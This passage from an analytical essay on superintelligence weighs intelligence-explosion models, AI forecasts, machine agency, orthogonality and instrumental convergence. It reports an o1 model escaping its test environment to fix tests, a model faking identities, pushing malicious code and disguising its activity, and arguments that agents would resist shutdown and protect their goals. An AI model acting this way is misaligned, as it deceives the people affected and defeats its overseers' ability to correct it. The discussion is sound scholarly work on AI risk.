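dI/dt = k × (1 + I) ÷ R(I)

where R(I) is recalcitrance, set to 1 at the start, and k = ln 2/18, or about 0.0385 per month. This value of k comes from Bostrom's assumption that human effort alone had been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months. The table gives the results for three assumptions about recalcitrance.

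| Recalcitrance | I after six months | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 1.70 | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 1.52 | 10.5 months | about 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 1.42 | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the equation gives ln(2I/(1 + I)) = kt. The first three doublings take 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at exactly 18 months, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Intelligence passes a thousand times its starting value less than a day before that point. Nothing physical can become infinite, and Bostrom said that recalcitrance would stop falling as 1/I when the system approached physical limits, if not sooner.

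If recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the system more intelligent, stays constant, intelligence grows roughly exponentially and eventually doubles every 18 months. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, the added difficulty offsets almost all the extra effort a smarter system contributes. Intelligence then grows by a nearly fixed amount each year, a little under half its starting level.

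The same feedback loop can take 18 months or two millennia to produce the same gain, depending on the returns to research, so the dispute is over those returns. The table also shows that the paths are hard to tell apart early on. They all start at the same rate, and after six months the fastest is only about 20% ahead of the slowest, so an observer would need a very good measure of intelligence to know which path the world was on.

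Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, or little resistance to improvement, around the human level. Developers could buy more computers once the system proved its worth, let it absorb vast amounts of written material, or find a missing piece of software that made everything else work. Thorstad considers the extra computers and reading plausible but thinks they would provide a limited boost. He notes that humanity collectively already has the knowledge in the Library of Congress, and that it has made people only so capable. Bostrom's argument about reading is also weaker now, because developers fed their systems much of the public internet well before those systems could do all that people do, and a machine can't gain again from material it has already used. Thorstad regards the missing piece of software as merely possible, and Bostrom offers no evidence for it.

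### Five objections to an explosion

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that growth would be fast enough, for long enough, to count as an explosion.

Sustained hyperbolic or exponential growth across several orders of magnitude is rare, so he thinks people should consider it unlikely until they have strong evidence for it. His example is population growth. The number of people rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 predicted that it would be infinite by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations has projected a population of about 11 billion by 2100.

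A commenter on *Summary*, a post about the paper on an effective altruism forum, replies that economic growth has been roughly hyperbolic over the long run, so it isn't extraordinary to expect the pattern to continue. That history does make hyperbolic growth less strange than it sounds. But population growth also followed a hyperbolic curve for a time, and anyone arguing from the curve alone would have been wrong to expect it to continue.

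Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, the American drug regulator approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, it approved fewer than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He sees no reason why smarter researchers would escape this, since the problems themselves become harder for anyone who works on them.

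Computer chips are the most relevant case, because Bostrom based his assumption of falling recalcitrance on chip capacity doubling steadily with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period, so each needed roughly 14% more research than the last. Suppose machines did all the research, and each doubling of capacity also doubled the amount of research they could do. The next doubling would need 1.14 times the work, but the workforce would be twice as large, so it would take only 57% as long. Growth would accelerate even though each doubling was harder. The forum commenter makes the general point that research effort can grow faster than difficulty. Thorstad infers from the chip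 figures that recalcitrance has been rising. The effort needed per doubling did rise, but Bostrom's equation uses the effort needed per unit of capacity, which fell enormously.

The calculation relies on the generous assumption that doubling chip capacity doubles the research machines can do. Thorstad disputes this in his objection about sublinear returns, citing work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

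The choice of performance scale matters here. Chess ratings are compressed, because a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one and 800 points means about a hundred to one. Steady growth in rating points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Measuring weather forecasts by how many days ahead they reach involves no such compression. Chalmers noticed the same difficulty with his own argument. If it succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. For predicting an explosion, the relevant scale is how much AI research a system can do, and neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure that. So sublinear returns seem to be Thorstad's most important objection, but his evidence doesn't settle it.

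Bottlenecks can also limit how fast machines improve. If a process has ten equal parts and machines can speed up only nine of them, the whole can never run more than ten times faster, however fast those nine become. In AI, possible bottlenecks include running large experiments and building chip factories, which takes years. These would severely limit an intelligence explosion unless machines could find ways around them, for instance by getting more from the chips they already have. Even then, the speed-up would be smaller than it would be without bottlenecks, but it might still be large by historical standards.

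The last objection concerns physical limits. Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, the energy circuits use produces dangerous heat, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Chalmers had conceded that physics rules out unlimited growth, but he thought human thinking was unlikely to be anywhere near the limit, since there is no reason to think evolution produced the best possible design. Physical limits therefore affect how far and how smoothly growth could continue more than whether machines could surpass people.

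The most extreme scenarios look poorly supported. Bostrom considered it likely that machines would go from human-level to superintelligent in anything from minutes to a few years. A takeoff within hours would require gains to become easier very quickly, with no bottlenecks, and nobody has given good evidence of either. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to Thorstad and other philosophical critics, similarly calls the extreme scenarios "highly improbable", but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI systems' abilities within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

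### What a slower route would look like

Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion, but accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He also defines an explosion as requiring very fast growth, and thinks even exponential growth that doubles intelligence every two years is often too slow to count. Yet growth at that rate would increase intelligence about a thousandfold in twenty years.

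One reader of the forum post asked why growth had to be sustained at all, since people would lose their place as the most intelligent agents soon after machines overtook them. Someone, apparently Thorstad, replied that a short burst of growth produces an impressive result without a break in history, as population growth did after 1800. Both can be right because they are describing different outcomes. A break so complete that nobody can see past it probably requires enormous growth, but for people to lose their place, machines only have to get ahead and stay ahead.

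Several of Thorstad's objections are much weaker against a slower route. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Bottlenecks still cause delays, but engineers have decades to deal with them. The burden of proof is also lighter, because a slower route doesn't require an unusual kind of growth.

Sublinear returns and physical limits could still slow progress. If each fixed step in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, three more steps take a thousand times as much. The expense of chips and electricity alone could stall progress below the human level in some fields. Better algorithms can reduce the computing power needed, but finding them also takes research, which may have diminishing returns of its own.

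Speed also affects whether one project gets far ahead of the others. Bostrom found that in six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century, the runner-up was between about one month and five years behind. If the decisive stage of AI development took a week, the leading project could finish it before its nearest rival started. If it took twenty years, several projects would probably go through it together, and people would have time to learn from the early machines. As Thorstad points out, anyone who expects a slow rise but still fears a single dominant machine has to explain how it would get ahead of its rivals.

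### Is a feedback loop already running?

AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI systems. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic said it used its own models to make the ratings. The exact figure calls for caution because the company has an interest in making its product look capable, though it also has some interest in not alarming regulators. Still, such a large rise in six months would be hard to explain by generous ratings alone.

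If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly, a very generous assumption, and the other 74% took as long as before, research would run 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. On the same assumption, machines would have to do half the work to double the pace, and 90% to increase it tenfold. This fits Anthropic's other finding, that there has been no sustained twofold acceleration. The calculation is crude, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and because a share of the work isn't the same as a share of the time. But it shows that a machine can lead a great deal of research before the overall pace changes much, and that the pace could then change quickly as the last human tasks disappeared.

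The absence of a twofold acceleration is evidence against the claim that an explosion is already well under way. It is only weak evidence about whether one is coming, because in Bostrom's model the loop becomes strong only when the system contributes more design effort than everyone else combined. By that standard, 26% would be an early stage, even if the figure measured effort exactly.

The kind of work matters as well as the amount. The small trial by Kirgis and colleagues suggested that machines are better at carrying out research than at judging what is worth doing. If machines can't yet speed up that judgement, it is a bottleneck in Thorstad's sense. Bostrom and Thorstad disagree about how much improvement research effort produces, and a rising share of machine-led work is evidence only of the effort. Better evidence about the feedback loop would come from tracking how much research,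 by people and machines together, each further gain in ability takes.

### Forecasts and what they forecast

Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different events. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave roughly a 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Such a closed feedback loop could still lead to slow growth if each successor were only slightly better than the last.

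In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second date is about four years later because its definition is stricter.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong records of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. To count as AGI, a system must outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the skilled forecasters. Combining the experts' two medians gives, very roughly, a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results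 suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, so these dates may be too late.

None of these forecasts is about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. To turn a date for AGI into a date for superintelligence, a forecaster also has to estimate the returns to research after AGI. One who accepts 2032 for AGI would add a year or two if they expect recalcitrance to fall as in Bostrom's example, but might add centuries if they expect it to rise steeply.

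## Would a superintelligence be an agent?

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention goals, but the best-known arguments for existential risk depend on the machine having them. In those arguments, a machine resists being switched off, or takes resources people need, because this helps it reach a goal. A system that only answered questions, however brilliantly, would not be dangerous in that way, though people could still misuse its answers.

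An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. The risk arguments depend on a particular kind of agent, one that chooses actions by their predicted effects on the world, looks for another route when something blocks the first, and plans far enough ahead for money, computers or allies to be worth acquiring. Agency comes in degrees, so a system can have some without being this kind of agent. A chess program, for example, predicts and adapts, but only on the board and only until the game ends.

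### Three accounts of agency

The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A thermostat qualifies, and so would almost any superintelligence connected to the outside world. This definition is useful to engineers but too broad to identify which systems are dangerous.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tied agency to prediction. In his terms, people take the "intentional stance" when they predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's moves by tracing its circuits, but a player who assumes that it "wants" to win can predict that it will capture an undefended queen. For Dennett, any system that people can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.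 His account suits the risk arguments because they are predictions about behaviour.

Other philosophers require more of an agent. Fourie traces the modern debate to Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an action is intentional if the agent can give its reasons when asked "Why?" Donald Davidson added that those reasons, a belief and a favourable attitude, must cause the action. Harry Frankfurt thought that a person must be able to reflect on their desires and want some of them not to prevail, as a reluctant addict does. Moral and legal accounts often add answerability, the capacity to accept blame and duties.

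Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, set the hardest test for machines. They say an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, have standards that come from its own need to survive, and actively regulate its exchanges with the world. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions in 2025 and concluded that current large language models are not agents.

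That conclusion may be right, but it isn't very reassuring. A guided missile has no stake in its own survival and cannot answer for what it does, yet it changes course when its target turns. Dennett's account is enough to predict whether a machine would work around its operators, though the richer accounts matter for deciding whom to blame.

The risk arguments don't require consciousness either. If a machine had experiences, people might owe it moral consideration, but whether it disables an off switch depends on how it selects actions. Consciousness would matter to the risk only if long-range planning required it, and nobody has shown that it does.

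### Oracle, genie, sovereign and tool

Bostrom's 2014 book describes four kinds of system that people might build. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command, such as building a bridge, and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has a broad, lasting mandate, such as ending disease, and pursues it without asking for approval at each step. A tool is software that has no goals of its own, like today's route planners but far more capable.

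An oracle looks safe because people can isolate it and decide what to do with its answers. Some answers, such as the solutions to certain mathematical puzzles, are also hard to find but easy to check. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen summarises Bostrom's worries about oracles. An oracle that aims to give correct answers might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Even an oracle that did neither could help its owner do harm.

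Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that tools would avoid such problems. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to choose. A tool calculates which action would best achieve a goal and shows the result to a person, while an agent calculates the same thing and then acts on it. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can turn an agent into a tool by removing the step where it acts.

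By the same reasoning, somebody could easily turn the tool back into an agent. Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a plan's summary may leave out the drawback people would care about most, and users check less as they come to trust the tool. Branwen adds that route planners already affect the world through the drivers who follow them, and that their directions can make traffic worse.

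### Superhuman services without a superhuman agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed that superhuman ability could arrive as a large collection of services, with no single agent in charge. His main example was translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would use it only to turn one text into another. Each job would end when the translation was finished, so the system would have no reason to gather resources for later.

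The collection could still be general, because one of the services would be developing new services. If a client asked for a system that designs aircraft, development services would work out what the client wanted, then build and test the system. AI could speed up AI research, as in Good's argument, without any one machine rewriting itself. Developers could also set systems to compete with and criticise one another, and could keep a tested component fixed while they improved others. Drexler concluded that self-modifying agents with open-ended goals would add little that services could not provide more safely.

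In an essay first published in 2016 against proposals like Karnofsky's, Branwen gives reasons to expect agents anyway. One is that competition favours removing human supervisors. If a supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, a firm gains an advantage by removing that person. In chess contests between human-computer teams, people at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007, Branwen writes, teams increasingly won because the humans on the other side had made mistakes. Customers also tend to want the result itself, as a traveller wants directions only in order to arrive.

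He also argues that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. A medical trial that adjusts as results come in can often reach an answer with fewer patients than one with a fixed plan, and a learning system can gain similarly by selecting its own data and experiments. An agent can also behave as a tool by only reporting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. As Branwen acknowledges, this assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also ignores the harm that failures can do. An owner might reasonably accept a less capable tool to avoid a rare disaster, though a rival might still choose the agent.

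Other writers think that tools would themselves tend to become agents. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan must consider all its owner's resources, including the tool itself. The best plan may then be to run the tool as an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It campaign website, which accompanies a book against building superintelligence, claims that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not engineers want that. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix faulty tests. One such case can't establish a general tendency, but it shows that limiting a model's task doesn't guarantee limits on how the model carries it out.

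Companies have built agents, as Branwen predicted. Claude's share of Anthropic's research and the trial by Kirgis and colleagues both involved systems that carry out long series of actions. But people set most of the tasks, and Drexler had allowed for agents that do limited jobs. The dispute is now mainly about whether competition will also produce sovereigns.

Drexler thought a superintelligence would not be an agent. Fast reactions are an advantage in markets and battles, so people have reason to hand tactical decisions to machines. Strategic decisions are slower, so people have time to evaluate a machine's advice before acting. This is a good reason for a general to keep the decision to start a war, but it is less convincing once the war has begun, because many tactical decisions can together determine the strategy before anyone reviews it. The argument also assumes that people can judge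 the advice, which they may be unable to do if the machine thinks much better than they do. Drexler expected that somebody would build open-ended agents unless others prevented it, and he warned that AI services might interact to produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

### Would intelligence force a machine to have a consistent goal?

One argument holds that any sufficiently advanced system will end up behaving like an agent with a single, consistent set of preferences, because inconsistency is costly. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with C:

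1. It pays 1 to swap C for B.
2. It pays 1 to swap B for A.
3. It pays 1 to swap A for C.

The system has C again but has lost 3. It loses another 3 each time somebody repeats the cycle, so philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses such cases to argue that rational preferences must follow expected utility theory.

In that theory, an agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and weights it by its probability. An even chance of outcomes worth 10 and 2 has an expected utility of 6, so the agent prefers it to a certain outcome worth 5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

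- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other is worse.

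*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies this reasoning to machines. He accepts that a real machine might still make circular choices where avoiding them takes too much computing, but argues that people couldn't spot those errors either, so the machine would look consistent to them.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem proves the link between avoiding losses and maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof doesn't mention exploitation. Money-pump arguments do, but they rely on further assumptions, the most doubtful of which concerns completeness.

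Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. A person may prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If the dollar makes no difference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. Someone might try to exploit the gap by trading her the album for her egg, then offering the egg back if she returns the album and pays a dollar. She could accept both trades and end up a dollar poorer.

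But she can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump of this kind and, if the agent can foresee the offers and plan for them, never requires it to act against its preferences. So an advanced system could avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. The agent must remember what it has refused, but a superintelligence could do that easily.

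Perfect consistency may also not be worth the effort. A money pump works only if somebody knows the system's preferences and can offer the right trades. Swindlers usually rely on lies or better information, which work just as well on a perfectly consistent victim. Three company directors who each have consistent preferences can also produce a cycle when they vote, with majorities for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Companies with such boards still survive in competitive markets. A developer might do better to spend computing power on detecting fraud than on removing every possible cycle.

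We would learn little about what advanced systems do from a proof that they maximise expected utility, because some utility function fits any behaviour. The system that paid 3 to end up with C could be maximising utility if it values having B at noon, A at one o'clock and C at two. Drexler notes that a system that does nothing, or acts only once, also qualifies. A translation system could satisfy all four conditions while having preferences only about the sentence it is translating.

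The coherence argument therefore supports the fairly weak conclusion that capable systems will probably be harder to exploit than less capable ones, because developers will tend to remove inconsistencies that cost money. It doesn't follow that capable systems will have a fixed goal, let alone one that covers the whole world and the distant future. Predicting that requires evidence about how people train the systems and what jobs they give them.

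### Do language models have goals, or play roles?

A language model on its own predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it to respond as a helpful character would, and into an agent by letting it use software and feeding the results back to it. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that people should think of such a system as playing a part.

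Shanahan and his colleagues used the game of twenty questions to illustrate how a chatbot might differ from a person. An honest player picks an object and then answers questions about it, but a model may answer without picking one. When the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers, and it may name a different one if someone reruns that step. On this view, a chatbot that says it wants to survive may be no more committed to surviving than the model was to the object. Shanahan and his colleagues did not find this wholly comforting, because a system that plays a character protecting itself can do real damage if it has access to email or a bank account.

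Their account described chatbots of 2023 well, but developers have since trained models much more heavily to complete long tasks, which rewards consistently pursuing a single goal. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for stable preferences by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes. It called preferences coherent if they were complete and transitive, and reported that larger models' choices were more coherent. This is some evidence that models do not merely improvise, although a well-written character also has consistent preferences.

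The method can make preferences look more complete than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of the data that developers collect from people. If respondents must always pick one option, they cannot report that two options are incomparable, and a fully rational person can appear inconsistent. Thornley's added dollar suggests a better test for models. A researcher could improve one option slightly and see whether the model's choices shift, as they would if the model had been indifferent between the options.

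According to Fourie, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had created several fake identities during a cybersecurity test. The model tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and when someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence that the model pursued useful subgoals nobody had programmed. The model may have been playing the role of a hacker, but the maintainer faced the same deception either way, so its behaviour may matter more than whether we call it an agent.

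The difference matters more for preventing a repeat. If the behaviour is part of a role the model is playing, changing the instructions or setting might end it. If it reflects a goal the model acquired in training, it may return in other settings, and an instruction to stop may only lead the model to hide it. Researchers can try to distinguish the two cases by varying the instructions and setting while keeping the opportunity for the behaviour the same.

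### When many copies act together

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the copies might together form an agent distinct from any one of them. Philosophers have long debated whether firms and states form agents in this way. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right. In List's account, as Fourie summarises it, an agent needs internal states that represent how things are, internal states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both.

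List and Pettit's best-known example involves voting. Suppose three reviewers decide whether to release a product, and the rule is to release it only if it is both safe and useful.

| Reviewer | Is it safe? | Is it useful? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each reviewer's own view is consistent. To be consistent, the group must sometimes overrule most of its members, for example by releasing a product that two of the three want to hold back. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes can't simply be inferred from its members' attitudes. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez disagrees about corporations. He holds that their actions always originate in people and that they have intentions only in an "as if" sense.

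Treating a fleet of AI copies as if it were an agent may be enough to predict what it would do, as it was with a single machine. Copies of one model would often vote alike, so they would need fewer procedures than a human committee to act consistently. But they don't necessarily share an aim. Two copies that negotiate for a buyer and a seller work against each other, and a million copies that each help a different customer are no more one agent than a million calculators are. Copies come much closer to being one agent when they share a task, exchange messages and divide up the work.

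Drexler thinks writers have been too quick to treat any group of advanced systems as one agent. A client can consult one system and ask its competitor to check the answer, which is impossible with a single agent. Systems that work as fixed functions also can't negotiate with one another. But developers lose this protection when they let copies keep memories and talk freely.

Group action also makes it harder to say who is responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents involving unauthorised actions. Fourie notes that nobody has attributed those actions to any particular agent, whether the companies or the developers who set up the tests. His typology classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations.

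| Bearer | Kind of agency | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual human | Moral | An adult who makes a moral choice | Conventional |
| Individual human | Legal | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Human group | Moral | A nation blamed for atrocities | Contested |
| Human group | Legal | A nation that owes reparations | Contested |
| Non-human group | Moral | A company blamed for a disaster | Contested |
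| Non-human group | Legal | A company that is sued | Conventional |
| Individual non-human | Moral | An AI system blamed for harm | Controversial |
| Individual non-human | Legal | An AI system held liable | Controversial |

The typology separates legal agency from moral agency, though it can't show whether a system is dangerous. The law already lets companies make contracts and holds them liable for damage without settling whether they have minds. Fourie suggests that it might one day give some AI systems a limited legal status in the same way, while still holding their developers and owners responsible.

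He concentrates on individual systems, but a coordinated fleet of copies would be more like a company, which the law conventionally treats as an agent. The comparison fails for penalties. A fine affects a company because the company has money and its owners want to keep it. A fleet of copies may own nothing, in which case a court would have to find another way to change its behavior.

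## What would a superintelligence want?

If a superintelligence did act as an agent, its behaviour would depend on its goals. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means to something else. According to the classic argument for existential risk, a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, and almost any final goal would give it the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

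### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have a lot of this skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on an island, or to make as many paperclips as possible. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be unintelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

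Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is only the claim that a brilliant machine that wants paperclips is possible. The strong form adds that designing this machine would be no harder than the goal itself requires, and that the machine would need no blind spot or twisted reasoning to keep wanting paperclips.

Yudkowsky supports the strong form by imagining aliens who pay people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty planning how to make paperclips. They would build factories, study metals and keep themselves fed. The same planning would work for a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake, so the strange goal need not make it less capable.

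Neither form of the orthogonality thesis implies that a paperclip maximiser is likely, or that engineers could give a machine whatever goal they liked. Bostrom warned that choosing a machine's goal might be hard even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. A forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that writers defend the modest claim that hostile machines are possible and then write as if they had shown that such machines are likely. The criticism is fair, but the modest claim still matters because, if it is true, nobody can assume that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be too wise to do harm. It also implies that a kind superintelligence is possible.

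### Would an intelligent machine see what is good?

The thesis resembles the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact without gaining a new final goal.

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. A realist can object that a superintelligence would discover moral facts the way it would discover facts about physics, and that it wouldn't turn people into paperclips once it understood that killing them was wrong.

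The usual reply is that a machine could know what is right without being moved to do it, just as a swindler may know that fraud is wrong. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three claims the realist needs: there are moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels any such agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. If each had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold would be one in eight. Häggström is also sceptical, but he accepts that the possibility lowers the risk somewhat.

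Bostrom's defence doesn't depend on Hume. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning around it. In the same way, a machine could lack whatever it takes to appreciate moral facts and still be very good at achieving its goals.

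Realism might not save people even if all three claims were true. If pleasure were the only good, a machine that understood this and acted on it might convert all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom discussed this case in his 2014 book and, as Häggström recalls, suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure.

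### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection, that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. To escape control, a machine would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. This is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in its own sense of the word, but if the sense changes between premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

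Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. To become dangerous, it would have to think about more than the board, for example by realising that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They argue that a machine able to think this widely could also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to assume that the machine could think about bribery but not about its own goals.

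Häggström replies that the machine could have all these thoughts, but that reflecting on its goal would rarely change it. The machine needs a standard to judge whether another goal would be better, and its standard is the number of games it wins. By that standard, switching goals nearly always looks like a mistake. He adds that being able to consider a claim doesn't mean accepting it. A more intelligent machine is less likely to accept a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

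One way to test the charge of ambiguity is to restate the argument without the word "intelligence". The first premise is then that a machine may be able to plan better than people in science, persuasion and war. The second is that a machine with this ability could have any of a huge range of goals. "Ability" means the same thing in both premises, and this ability is what would put the machine beyond human control. So the argument probably doesn't rest on an ambiguity.

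Müller and Cannon's question is still open. People sometimes revise their deepest goals after thinking about them, and Häggström's answer assumes a machine with one fixed goal that it uses to judge every other. He admits this is slightly circular. A machine with several conflicting goals might change a good deal on reflection, though not necessarily in a direction people would like. Häggström also reports the researcher Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that reflection might lead machines to one of a limited number of stable goals. Designers would then have to make sure a machine started close enough to a good one.

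### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that some of a superintelligence's behaviour would be predictable even if it could have almost any final goal. He described "drives", such as the drive to improve itself, that would appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means.

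Bostrom's list begins with self-preservation. An agent usually has a better chance of reaching a future goal if it is still around to work on it, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to protect its final goal, because if that goal changed, it would stop working towards the original one. In Yudkowsky's analogy, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. The other items on the list are greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, which help with most projects.

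Modest goals don't automatically remove the problem. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again, since each check slightly raises the probability that there are 32. It would keep checking unless something else it valued gave it a reason to stop. A designer could supply that reason, perhaps by making the machine prefer to use fewer resources, which would counteract the drive in Omohundro's sense.

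Bostrom also listed exceptions. An agent might change its final goal if others would only make deals with agents whose goals they trusted. Häggström gives a more extreme case. A stronger AI captures the paperclip machine and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine agrees, but will destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find if the machine refuses. The machine can then best serve its goal by giving it up. Intelligence isn't always worth keeping either. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

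*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. That may be right about rationality. But a machine that ranks its plans by expected paperclips does so before its goal changes, so it will give a low rank to any plan that would make it indifferent to paperclips.

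The argument's most serious weakness is the step from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent would do. Bostrom wrote that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow replies in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Buying a lottery ticket slightly raises the chance of paying off a mortgage, but few people would call it a sensible way to do it.

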